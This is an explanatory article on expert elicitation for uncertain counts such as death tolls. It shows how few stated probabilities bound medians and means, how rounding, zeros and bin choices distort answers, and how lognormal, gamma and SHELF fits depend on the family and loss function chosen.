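# Fitting a full probability distribution to a few expert-stated probabilities about a count

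## What a few stated probabilities settle and what they leave open

In expert elicitation, people who know a subject state their uncertainty about it as probabilities. Analysts use it when records are too thin or unreliable for an ordinary statistical estimate. The unknown is often a count, such as deaths in a war, cases of a disease, or incidents at a certain type of plant. No expert can give a separate probability for every possible count from zero into the thousands, so the survey asks about a few round numbers or ranges, and the analyst gets back perhaps four to ten probabilities.

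The people who use those answers usually need figures the survey did not ask for. An insurer whose cover starts at 30 deaths wants the probability of 30 or more, but the survey may have asked only about 10 and 100. A safety agency that has to rank hazards wants the average toll. A modeller running a simulation has to draw counts at random in the right proportions, which requires a probability for every possible count. Fitting a distribution produces these probabilities from the few that were stated. The stated probabilities do not determine the result by themselves, so it helps to work out what they do determine before adding anything to them.

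### Four answers about one kind of accident

Suppose a survey asks an expert how many people one kind of accident will kill worldwide next year, and the expert gives a 60% chance of at least one death, a 30% chance of at least 10, a 10% chance of at least 100, and a 2% chance of at least 1,000.

Let N be the number of deaths. N is a count quantity, meaning an uncertain number that can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The four values in the questions are thresholds, and the four answers are exceedance probabilities, where P(N≥n) is the probability that N is at least n. The answers are P(N≥1) = 0.60, P(N≥10) = 0.30, P(N≥100) = 0.10 and P(N≥1,000) = 0.02.

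Subtracting each answer from the one before it gives bins, which are ranges of values with one probability each. This expert gives 0.40 to no deaths, 0.30 to 1–9 deaths, 0.20 to 10–99, 0.08 to 100–999 and 0.02 to 1,000 or more. The last is an open top bin, which has no upper limit. Many surveys ask for bin probabilities directly, which gives the same information if the dividing points are the same.

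The answers also give points on the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that N is at or below each value. Because N is a whole number, P(N≤9) = 1 − P(N≥10), so the threshold at 10 fixes the CDF at 9, not at 10. The expert's CDF is 0.40 at 0, 0.70 at 9, 0.90 at 99 and 0.98 at 999. The answers do not fix its value at any other count.

For the insurer's question about 30 deaths, the four answers only require P(N≥30) to be between 0.10 and 0.30. It is at least 0.10 because every outcome with 100 or more deaths also has 30 or more, and at most 0.30 because every outcome with 30 or more also has 10 or more. An expert who thinks a toll in the 10–99 bin would always be below 30 holds P(N≥30) = 0.10, and one who thinks it would always be 30 or more holds 0.30, yet both would give the same four answers. The bounds can be wider for a range that straddles a threshold.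 The probability of a toll between 5 and 30 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50, because the answers allow all the probability in the 1–9 and 10–99 bins to fall inside that range, or none of it.

Above the last threshold, the four answers set an upper limit on the probability but no useful lower limit. P(N≥100,000) cannot exceed 0.02, because P(N≥1,000) does not, but it can be 0. The answers are therefore consistent both with a catastrophe on that scale being impossible and with its having a one-in-fifty chance.

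The stated probabilities constrain percentiles better. The median, the value with half the probability on either side, must lie between 1 and 9 deaths, and the 95th percentile between 100 and 999. Only percentiles in the open top bin have no upper limit, so the 99th percentile must be at least 1,000 but could be a million.

### How far the mean can move

The mean is the sum of each possible count multiplied by its probability. Among the distributions that the answers allow, the mean is smallest when all of each bin's probability is on the lowest value in the bin, and largest when it is all on the highest.

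| Deaths next year | Probability | Least it adds to the mean | Most it adds to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–9 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 10–99 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 19.8 |
| 100–999 | 0.08 | 8.0 | 79.9 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.02 | 20.0 | no limit |
| Total | 1.00 | 30.3 | no limit |

So the expert's mean is at least about 30 deaths, but it has no upper limit and can even be infinite if the probabilities in the top bin shrink slowly enough. The number of people alive is a natural cap on the death toll. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the staff who compile a database of conflict deaths, restricts the true toll to whole numbers below the Earth's population. With a cap of 8 billion, the top bin can add up to 0.02 × 8 billion, so the expert's mean is at most about 160 million. This bound is correct, though it would be absurd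 as a forecast. The most the top bin can add falls in proportion to the cap. The mean is at most about 20,100 if no such accident year can kill more than a million people, and about 302 if none can kill more than 10,000. But these bounds depend mostly on the cap, which the expert did not supply.

Two-thirds of the lower limit of 30.3 also comes from the top bin, to which the expert gives only a 2% chance. Even without the top bin, the other bins could contribute anywhere from about 10 to about 102 deaths, a tenfold range, because each bin is ten times as wide as the one below it.

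Asking about a higher threshold still leaves the mean poorly determined. If the expert added that P(N≥10,000) = 0.003, the lowest possible mean would rise from about 30 to about 57, because some of the probability would have to be at 10,000 or above. The mean would still have no upper limit without a cap on N, and a cap of 8 billion people would still allow a mean of 24 million.

Economists have computed such bounds for real forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks macroeconomic forecasters each quarter for the probabilities that US growth and inflation will fall in each of a set of ranges, with the lowest and highest ranges open-ended. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) bounded the median and mean of 3,173 of these forecasts, made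 by 116 people between 1992 and 2004. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to inflation of 0–1%, 1–2%, 2–3%, 3–4% and 4–5%. The median must then lie between 2% and 3%, and the mean between 1.8% and 2.8%. In another, the forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to falling prices and 0.6 to inflation of 8% or more. The median must then be at least 8%, but the mean could be anything because both ranges are open-ended.

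The mean had no finite bound in 363 of the 3,173 forecasts, about one in nine. The median was always bounded, because no forecaster put most of the probability in an open-ended range. In the remaining 2,810 forecasts, the bounds on the mean and the median were each one percentage point apart, which was narrow enough to be useful without fitting a curve. In the first-quarter surveys, 17% of the single-number growth forecasts lay outside the possible range for the forecaster's own mean, so those forecasters were not reporting their means.

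We should not expect such narrow bounds for death tolls. Those bounds were narrow because the closed ranges were all one point wide and most professional forecasters left the open ones empty. Households use the open ranges more often. In *Learning from Survey Density Forecasts*, Almuzara, Crump and colleagues (2026) found that 65,423 of 140,942 responses to a US consumer survey put some probability on an open range, such as prices rising by 12% or more, so the mean was unbounded on at least one side for nearly half the sample. Few experts on rare disasters would want to leave the top range empty, because that would mean claiming that a very large disaster cannot happen.

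### What has to be added

Econometricians call this situation partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions together narrow a quantity to a range rather than a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, summarizes the logic as "assumptions + data → conclusions" and distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of small samples. A larger sample reduces statistical noise but doesn't fill a gap in what the questions covered. Likewise, if a thousand experts answered the same four questions, the insurer would learn a good deal about how experts differ, but each expert's P(N≥30) would be no better determined than before.

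Closing the gap therefore requires an assumption, and some assumptions are stronger than others. The cap at the world's population is a very weak one. A somewhat stronger assumption is that larger tolls are never more likely than smaller ones, so that 31 deaths is no more probable than 30. That narrows P(N≥30) from 0.10–0.30 to roughly 0.11–0.26. It still sets no upper limit on the mean, since the 2% in the top bin could be spread thinly over an enormous range. Assuming that the probabilities change smoothly narrows the possibilities further. The strongest assumption is the usual one, that the distribution belongs to a chosen family, a set of distributions that share one formula and differ only in a few parameters. Fitting a family gives a single number for each quantity, including P(N≥30), P(N≥100,000) and, where it exists, the mean.

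A good fit to an expert's answers is weak evidence that a distribution family is the right one. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) plots an expert's judgements of the median and quartiles with three curves running exactly through them: a normal distribution, a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and a Cauchy distribution. The curves differ where the expert made no judgement. If the quartiles are one unit either side of the median, the chance of a value more than ten units above the median is less than one in 100 billion under the normal distribution, about one in 2,600 under the t distribution, and about one in 32 under the Cauchy. In *Uncertainties in Prior Elicitations*, Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) object that the usual practice of fitting a family forces the expert's beliefs into that family's shape and ignores other distributions that would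 have fitted equally well. Almuzara and colleagues similarly argue that, even when a family reproduces a respondent's answers perfectly, the mean has a single value only because that family was chosen.

Fitting can still be reasonable. An insurer cannot set a premium from a probability "somewhere between 0.10 and 0.30" without some further rule, and some assumptions are well supported. But assumptions about the world or the expert can be wrong. When Engelberg and colleagues fitted curves, they closed the open ranges by letting no distribution extend beyond the most extreme values seen in the United States since 1930, which for inflation meant 12% in either direction. That is sensible, but it rules out any outcome more extreme than those seen in that period. Manski calls this tradeoff the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

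### Two kinds of extrapolation

Estimating a probability for a threshold between two that the survey asked about, such as 30 deaths, is interpolation. The stated probabilities bound the answer from both sides, which limits the error a poor assumption can cause. Extrapolation is harder, and the word covers two tasks that need different assumptions.

One kind of extrapolation is to higher values of the same count, such as the probability that the accident kills 100,000 people next year. The expert's answers still cap this probability at 0.02, but the analyst has to add a view about how fast the probabilities shrink above 1,000. Records of very large accidents can inform that view, as can physical limits such as how many people can be within reach of one.

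An analyst may also apply the answers to a case that the survey did not include, such as a different kind of accident or the same kind five years from now. The answers then no longer give even an upper limit. The expert stated four probabilities about one count, and any probability about another count could be anywhere between 0 and 1 until the analyst assumes something about how the two counts are related.

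The war-deaths survey involves both. Vesco and colleagues surveyed 13 people who code reports for the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deaths in organised violence around the world. They asked what an event's true toll was likely to be, given its recorded toll, for 19 recorded tolls from 0 to 100,000. For a recorded toll of 13, the bins ran from 0 up to an open top bin of more than 50, and one coder gave that top bin a probability of 1%. Estimating the chance that such an event really killed 500 people means extrapolating within that coder's answers. The researchers also wanted a distribution for a recorded toll of 37, which was not among the 19.

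The survey asked about recorded tolls of 24 and 40, so using those answers to estimate beliefs about a recorded toll of 37 is probably fairly safe. But no coder gave a probability for 37, and the estimate assumes that beliefs change in a regular way from one recorded toll to the next. That assumption can fail because of the program's own conventions. When a news report mentions "many" deaths and gives no number, the coders enter 3, so a recorded 3 often means three or more, while a recorded 4 is more precise. An analyst who had answers only for 2 and 4, and drew a smooth line between them, would get 3 wrong.

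## Preparing the experts' answers

Before fitting a distribution, the analyst has to turn the answers into points that a distribution can go through. Some answers contradict each other, and most are rounded. The form of the questions also affects the answers in ways that later calculations can't fully correct, so part of the preparation has to happen before the survey goes out.

### Answers that contradict each other

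Exceedance probabilities cannot rise with the threshold, because every year with at least 1,000 deaths also has at least 100. Suppose the expert had given 10% for 100 or more deaths and 12% for 1,000 or more. It is best to show the expert both answers and ask which is wrong. If that is impossible, the analyst can replace both with their average, 11%. This removes the contradiction with the smallest change in squared differences, but it gives tolls of 100 to 999 zero probability, and the expert is unlikely to believe that. It is therefore safer to treat the pair as one rough estimate than as two good ones.

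Bin probabilities have to add up to 100%, and forms that show a running total prevent most errors. Krüger and Pavlova, who studied measures of forecasters' uncertainty, found that fewer than 0.4% of answers in two US surveys did not add up. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, asked 1,301 Americans to spread 100% over ranges of future inflation, and 20 gave answers that did not add up to 100% even after a prompt.

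When an expert's bin probabilities don't add up to 100%, the usual repair is to rescale them by dividing each one by the total. If the expert gives 45%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the total is 105%, and dividing by 1.05 turns the top bin's 2% into about 1.9%. Subtracting one percentage point from each of the five bins would also bring the total to 100%, but it would halve the top bin's probability, and so halve the minimum that bin can add to the mean.

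Rescaling is the wrong fix when the error is probably in one bin. If an expert enters 40%, 30%, 20% and 8% and leaves the top box (1,000 or more deaths) blank, the missing 2% more likely belongs in that box. Rescaling would spread it over the four lower bins and make 1,000 or more deaths impossible, which cuts the lowest possible mean from 30.3 to 10.5.

If the survey also asked for a single best guess, the analyst can check it against the bin probabilities. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, did this for the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1981 to 2019. In forecasts made in the first quarter for the following year, more than a fifth of the best guesses lay outside the range of means allowed by the forecaster's own bin probabilities. The fault was generally in the bin probabilities, which were less accurate than usual when the two disagreed,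 while the best guesses were not. For a count like accident deaths, the check only works if the survey defined "best guess". A best guess of 5 deaths is consistent with the example expert's answers if it is a median. It contradicts them if it is a mean, which must be at least 30, or the most probable single value, which is 0.

### Rounded answers

Professional forecasters round probabilities heavily. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, found that more than half of their stated probabilities of a fall in US output in the current quarter were multiples of 10%. In simulations, rounding made these forecasts of a single yes-or-no event only slightly less accurate. Rounding matters more in a survey about deaths, where each percentage point in the top bin contributes at least ten deaths to the mean.

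A stated probability is therefore better treated as a range. Clements describes a method by Manski and Molinari that looks at all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then replaces each answer with an interval. The example expert's 60%, 30% and 10% are all multiples of 10, but the 2% shows that this person uses finer steps for small probabilities. These are reasonable working ranges, though another analyst might choose slightly different ones:

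| Deaths next year | Stated probability | Working range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 60% | 55–65% |
| 10 or more | 30% | 25–35% |
| 100 or more | 10% | 8–12% |
| 1,000 or more | 2% | 1–3% |

With these ranges, the insurer's P(N≥30) can lie between 0.08 and 0.35, instead of between 0.10 and 0.30. The lowest possible mean, previously 30.3 deaths, is now between 19 and 42. About four-fifths of that spread comes from the 1–3% range for the probability of 1,000 or more deaths.

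Almuzara and colleagues build such ranges into a calculation by requiring a bin's probability to lie within a fixed distance of the stated figure, rather than to equal it. The distance should be smaller for small probabilities, since 2.5 percentage points either way would be sensible for an answer of 30% but would let an answer of 2% fall to zero. An answer of 50% may need a much wider range, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

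### Stated zeros and certainties

Some experts answer exactly 0% or 100%. This was common in the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks AI researchers when machines will reach various milestones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates the raw answers. At least half of those asked for the probability that machines could do every occupation within ten years said 0%.

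Answers of 0% or 100% cause trouble for any method that uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If a fitting procedure measures misfit by differences in log odds, every curve that gives the event any probability has an infinite error, so the errors cannot be used to choose between them. Log loss, another common measure of misfit, can handle a stated 0%, but it becomes infinite if the curve gives zero probability to something the expert thought possible. When an analyst combines several experts' odds by taking their geometric mean, one answer of 0% makes the result zero, however many experts disagree, and the result is undefined if another expert said 100%.

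How to treat a stated 0% or 100% depends on what the expert meant. Some are literally true. If a death has already occurred this year, P(N≥1) is 1. If the count concerns a plant where an accident could reach at most 500 people, P(N≥1,000) is 0, and the fitted distribution should stop at 500. More often, 0% means "too small to bother with", and the analyst can treat it as a range from 0% to about 0.5%.

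A fit that needs a single number also needs a floor, a small probability that replaces zero, and the choice of floor can matter a lot. In Adamczewski's example, two experts state 1% and 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of about 3.2%. If the first expert had said 0.1%, the combined probability would be 1.0%. So an analyst who replaces a stated 0% with 1% rather than 0.1% can triple the combined answer without any new evidence. In the death-toll example, a floor of 0.5% on the top bin adds at least five deaths to the mean, and a floor of 0.1% adds at least one. It is worth running the calculation with two floors and going back to the expert if the decision changes.

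Dropping the awkward answers is simpler but biases the sample. Almuzara and colleagues left out people who put 100% in a single bin, and people who put 0% in a bin between two they had used, because the standard fits they wanted to compare against do not work on such answers. Krüger and Pavlova found that 12.6% of answers about one-year inflation in the same household survey used only one bin. Leaving those out removes the most confident answers.

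### Asking for probabilities or for values

A survey can ask for the probability of reaching a given threshold, as in "What is the chance of at least 100 deaths?", or for the threshold that matches a given probability, as in "What toll has a 10% chance of being reached?" An expert with a settled distribution in mind would describe the same curve either way.

The 2023 AI survey tested this on a large scale. Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within given numbers of years, and the other half gave the number of years until it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The table has Adamczewski's figures for two milestones. The forecasts are included only to show the gap between the two formats.

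| Milestone | Median answers when asked for years | Median answers when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

People who gave probabilities put the milestones later than people who named years. For the task milestone, those who gave probabilities reached 50% at 40 years, and those who named years reached it at 20. The gap was as large for a single job, retail salesperson. The median probability given for 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of the people who named a year for 50% chose 2043 or earlier.

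The wording affected the answers even more than the format did. The two milestones are nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet in the survey's original analysis, the median year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski points out other differences between the questions. Only the task version told people to assume no major disruption to science, and the occupation version came after a series of questions about particular jobs.

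We cannot tell from the survey which format is more accurate, because the milestones had not been reached when people answered. Adamczewski pools the two formats, which is reasonable if neither is clearly better, but the spread of the pooled answers then reflects both disagreement between experts and the effect of the question format.

For a count with many zeros, fixed thresholds have a practical advantage. The example expert gives a 40% chance of no deaths, so the answer at the 10th, 25th or 40th percentile is 0, and the analyst learns only that zero has at least that much probability. Asking for the probability of one or more deaths gives 60%, which implies the 40% chance of none. Asking for values at fixed probabilities can also produce extremely large answers. When the AI survey asked how many years it would take for full automation of occupations to become 10% likely, the median answer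 was 40 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 508,000. A probability can't exceed 100%, so one careless answer distorts the mean less.

Still, one question that asks for a value is useful at the top of the range, because a fixed threshold there shows the expert how large a toll the surveyor has in mind. The survey could ask what toll has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded. The example expert gave 2% to 1,000 or more, so their answer should be at least 1,000. If it is 800, the two answers conflict, and the expert can say which to believe.

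### How the bins change the answers

People's probabilities depend on how the survey divides the possibilities into bins, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found this bias in five studies. They suggested that people start by giving every bin an equal probability, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, reports in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* that a 2025 repeat of earlier experiments was mostly successful but found weaker effects.

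Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the person's support for an event and an equal share for each bin. This distorts small tail probabilities most. If, for illustration, the equal share has a weight of 10% and there are five bins, a true belief of 40% in no deaths is stated as 38%, but a true belief of 2% in 1,000 or more deaths is stated as 3.8%. If the survey splits the top bin at 10,000, making six bins, the top two together get 5.1%. Rescaling cannot correct this, because the answers already add up to 100%. Asking about each threshold separately may not help either. If the expert treats "1,000 or more" and "fewer than 1,000" as two bins, the equal share is one half, and the 2% is stated as 6.8%.

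The largest recent experiments concern household inflation surveys. Becker and colleagues gave each US respondent one of 13 versions of the same question, which differed only in their bins. The average forecast was −0.3% when they moved the scale down by 12 percentage points and 8.2% when they moved it up by 12 points. Doubling the width of the bins doubled the measured uncertainty. People used about six bins on average, whatever the width.

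Splitting bins had a similar effect. People assigned 13% of the probability to inflation between −2% and 2% when two bins covered that range, and 20% when six bins did. A German survey of about 4,100 households found almost the same proportional increase. Better-educated and more financially literate people were affected about as much as everyone else. But the choice of bins did not significantly change the single-number forecasts people gave immediately afterwards, which suggests that the bins distorted the reported probabilities rather than people's expectations.

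Bin width also affects professionals' answers. In 2014 the Survey of Professional Forecasters halved the width of its bins for one measure of inflation. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, found that the measured standard deviation of the forecasts fell by about a third, while uncertainty about two other inflation measures, whose bins had not changed, stayed about the same. They estimate that measured uncertainty varies with the bin width raised to the power 0.56. A power of 0 would mean that forecasters reported the same beliefs whatever the bin width, and a power of 1 would mean that they put the same probabilities in the bins whatever the width.

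None of these studies asked for estimates of death tolls, but the same expert would probably assign more probability to very large tolls on a form that runs to a million deaths than on one that stops at 1,000. One reason, Becker and colleagues suggest, is that people may take the scale as a hint about what the surveyor considers plausible.

### Where to put the thresholds

A survey about a count that could range from 0 to 10,000 should ask about zero separately. Whether anything happens is often a different question from how bad it is, and a bin of 0–9 deaths would mix the two. Because counts are whole numbers, the bins should be labelled 10–99 and 100–999 rather than "10 to 100" and "100 to 1,000", which both include 100.

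Above zero, the thresholds should rise by a constant factor. If the survey had asked about 1, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 deaths, the example expert would have put between 50% and 58% in the range from 1 to 249, and very little in each of the next three bins. These answers would not show whether a typical accident year kills 2 people or 200. Thresholds that rise by a factor of ten spread a few points across the whole range. A factor of about three, as in 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, narrows the gaps further but requires seven questions instead of four. A constant factor also avoids crowding several bins into one part of the range, which would draw extra probability there.

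At least one threshold should be at or near the value that matters to the decision. The insurer whose cover starts at 30 deaths should ask about 30, so that the stated answers give P(N≥30) directly, subject to rounding. With steps of three, 30 is already on the scale, so the insurer need not add a threshold that makes the spacing uneven.

The highest threshold should be high enough that the expert puts only a small probability above it. The top range in the New York Fed's household survey is inflation of 12% or more. Becker and colleagues report that respondents put less than 7% of their probability in this range on average between 2017 and 2019, but more than a fifth in March 2022. By then, the survey recorded little about how respondents spread a large part of their probability.

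One remedy is to fit the scale to each respondent. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* describes two large experiments in which centring the bins on each household's forecast reduced contradictions and the use of open-ended bins. For deaths, centring on a best guess of 5 could leave large tolls off the form. It is better to ask first for the highest toll the expert can imagine and continue the thresholds at least one step beyond it. Experts will then see different thresholds, so the survey should also give everyone a common set, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

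## Fitting a standard distribution

The usual way to turn a few stated probabilities into a full distribution is to fit a standard one. The analyst chooses a family of distributions and a loss function (a measure of how far a distribution is from the stated probabilities), then searches for the parameter values that minimize the loss. A computer does the search almost instantly, so most of the thought should go into choosing the family and the loss function.

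### A lognormal through two points

The lognormal family is a natural first choice for a death toll. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It is always positive, and it allows most outcomes to be small and a few to be enormous. It has two parameters, the log-mean μ and the log-standard deviation σ, which are the mean and standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. If X is lognormal, then

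P(X ≥ x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the CDF of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

X can be any positive number, but a death toll N is a whole number. The simplest way to get N from X is to round down, so an X of 10 or more but less than 11 gives 10 deaths, and an X below 1 gives none. Then P(N≥10) = P(X≥10), and the same holds at the other thresholds.

Two stated probabilities are enough to determine μ and σ. Suppose the expert gives probability p₁ to x₁ or more and p₂ to x₂ or more. Convert each probability to a normal score, z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), which is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Then

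σ = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

μ = ln x₁ − z₁σ

The example expert gave a probability of 0.10 to 100 or more deaths and 0.02 to 1,000 or more. The corresponding normal scores are 1.282 and 2.054, and the natural logarithms of 100 and 1,000 are 4.605 and 6.908. Dividing the difference between the logarithms by the difference between the scores gives σ = 2.303 / 0.772 ≈ 2.98. Then μ = 4.605 − 1.282 × 2.98 ≈ 0.78.

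This calculation doesn't use the answers at 1 and 10 deaths, so they can test the fit. The fitted curve gives P(N≥1) = 0.604 and P(N≥10) = 0.305, against stated values of 0.60 and 0.30. That is about as good as a fit can be, given how coarsely people round.

An analyst can check in advance whether a lognormal will fit by plotting the normal scores against the logarithms of the thresholds, which gives a straight line if the distribution is lognormal. For this expert, the score rises by 0.778, 0.757 and 0.772 over the three successive factors of ten, so the line is almost straight, but real answers rarely fit this closely.

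The fitted curve gives estimates that the survey did not cover. The insurer's P(N≥30) is 0.19, within the 0.10–0.30 range consistent with the survey answers. The chance of 100,000 or more deaths is about 0.00016, or one in 6,200. The mean of a lognormal is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is about 187 deaths here, although the median is about 2.

The mean is suspect because about 82% of it comes from tolls of 1,000 or more, and about 27% from tolls of 100,000 or more. The expert gave only one probability, 0.02, for all tolls of 1,000 or more, and the lognormal formula determined how that probability was spread among them.

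### Measuring the misfit

With more than two answers, a two-parameter curve will usually miss some of them, and the loss function determines which ones. Write pᵢ for the stated probability at threshold i and qᵢ for the curve's probability there. Write bⱼ for the stated probability of bin j and cⱼ for the curve's. Three common loss functions are:

- Squared error: Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²
- Log loss: −Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]
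- Absolute difference over bins: Σ |bⱼ − cⱼ|

Squared error gives the same result for exceedance and cumulative probabilities, because each is one minus the other. It depends only on the size of the gap between the expert's probability and the curve's. If the expert says 0.020 and the curve gives 0.002, the gap is 0.018 and the penalty is 0.000324. If the expert says 0.500 and the curve gives 0.518, the penalty is also 0.000324. But the first miss turns a one-in-50 chance into a one-in-500 chance. At the threshold of 1,000 deaths, it also reduces the lowest possible mean by at least 16 deaths.

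Log loss distinguishes the two misses. Even a perfect fit has a nonzero log loss, so the relevant figure is the excess over the minimum. That excess is 0.0282 for the first miss and 0.00065 for the second, about 44 times smaller.

The absolute difference summed over bins has the same weakness in the tail as squared error, and it also doesn't depend on how far probability has moved. It is 0.04 whether 0.02 shifts from "no deaths" to "10–99 deaths" or to "1,000 or more". Squared error at the thresholds increases with the distance. The first shift makes the curve wrong by 0.02 at two thresholds, for a total of 0.0008, and the second makes it wrong by 0.02 at all four, for a total of 0.0016.

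For the example expert, the choice of loss function makes little difference:

| Lognormal fit | P(N≥1) | P(N≥10) | P(N≥100) | P(N≥1,000) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the expert | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.020 | at least 30 |
| Through the points at 100 and 1,000 | 0.604 | 0.305 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 187 |
| Smallest squared error | 0.599 | 0.302 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 183 |
| Smallest log loss | 0.599 | 0.302 | 0.099 | 0.020 | 189 |
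| Smallest absolute difference over bins | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.019 | 169 |

This agreement is partly luck, because the four answers happen to lie close to one lognormal. Suppose the expert's 2% for 1,000 or more deaths was rough, and a more careful answer would have been anywhere from 1% to 3%. Across that range, the fitted probability under squared error stays at about 2%, and the mean only moves from about 168 to about 201. If the lognormal instead has to pass through the answers at 100 and 1,000, the mean moves from about 67 to about 1,170. The squared-error mean looks stable mainly because the other three answers almost entirely determine the curve, even though the answer at 1,000 matters most to the mean.

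A second invented expert gives 70% to at least one death, 20% to at least 10, 5% to at least 100 and 2% to at least 1,000. This expert thinks large accidents are unusual but that a large accident could easily be very large. The normal scores rise by 1.37, 0.80 and 0.41 over successive factors of ten, far from the equal steps of a straight line, so no lognormal can fit well.

| Lognormal fit, second expert | P(N≥1) | P(N≥10) | P(N≥100) | P(N≥1,000) | Mean |
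|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the expert | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | at least 25 |
| Smallest squared error | 0.696 | 0.210 | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 11 |
| Smallest log loss | 0.650 | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 35 |

The squared-error curve looks reasonable on a plot because it stays within about three percentage points of every stated probability. But it puts the chance of 1,000 or more deaths at about one in 3,500, when the expert said one in 50, and its mean of 11 is less than half the lowest mean that the expert's answers allow. Log loss gives a better tail probability of 0.005, but that is still a quarter of the stated value, and the fit at 1 and 10 deaths is worse. The misfit comes from the distribution family, so changing the loss function only changes where it occurs.

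Comparing every fitted mean with the bounds implied by the stated probabilities takes a minute and catches errors that a plot of the curve would not show.

### Gamma curves in the AI survey

The largest published test of these choices uses the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which each respondent gave three year-probability pairs for a milestone. Earlier analyses had fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers by minimizing squared error. The gamma distribution describes positive quantities and has two parameters and a tail that shrinks roughly exponentially. A two-parameter curve can fit two points exactly but generally not three, so the fitted curves differed from what many respondents had said.

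Adamczewski found that when a gamma could not match all three answers, it tended to fit two of them almost exactly and miss the third badly. In the worst fits, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one, never the 50% one. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That changes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1, but the probabilities differ by only 0.0998, so the squared-error penalty is about 0.01.

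Adamczewski informally estimated that squared error gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses. Log loss avoided these extreme misses, although the two methods gave similar curves for most people. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly, and tried other standard families such as the Weibull. None of these changes much affected the pooled curve for all respondents.

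Adamczewski suggests that the pooled curve held steady because most of the individual fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding why. Averaging probably explains part of it. If the pooled curve averages the probabilities of 100 people, a ten-point error in one person's fit moves the average by a tenth of a point. Errors in opposite directions also cancel.

Neither reason can be relied on for a panel on rare disasters, because such panels are often small and their members' errors may all go in the same direction. If ten experts all gave the second expert's answers, lognormals fitted by squared error would put the pooled chance of 1,000 or more deaths at 0.0003 instead of 0.02, and averaging would not reduce the error. The pooled mean is even more sensitive to a single expert's fitted curve. If one expert in ten has a fitted curve with a mean of 100,000 deaths, the pooled mean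 rises to at least 10,000, even if that curve hardly changes the pooled probability at any threshold.

Individual fits also matter when the analyst shows them to the experts. An expert who stated 90% and sees a fitted probability of 99.98% has good reason to distrust the exercise.

### Letting software choose the family

Many analysts leave the choice of family to software. A common option is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which combines templates and guidance for running an elicitation with a package for the statistical language R. In *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials and found that over half used some variation of SHELF. SHELF's guidance is to compare several fitted distributions, but only one of the 41 publications reported doing so. When a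 family chosen in advance fitted poorly, researchers often seem to have kept it for mathematical convenience.

The package described in *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (Oakley, 2025) fits several families of distributions to an expert's cumulative probabilities by least squares, choosing the parameters that give the smallest squared error. If the user sets no limits, it fits a normal, a Student t (a bell curve with heavier tails) and a skew-normal (a lopsided bell curve). If the user sets a lower limit, such as zero, it also fits a gamma, a lognormal and a log-Student-t (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a Student t). If the user sets an upper limit too, it adds a beta, which lies between the two limits, and mirror images of the gamma, lognormal and log-Student-t that measure distance below the upper limit.

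The package then reports the family with the smallest sum of squared errors as the best fit. Oakley notes that with only three answers this is likely to be the skew-normal, because it has three parameters and most of the others have two. A user who cares about the tail can give each answer a weight. Weights of 1/(p(1 − p)) make squared error behave much like log loss when the errors are small. For the example expert, the answer at 1,000 deaths then gets about 12 times the weight of the answer at one death.

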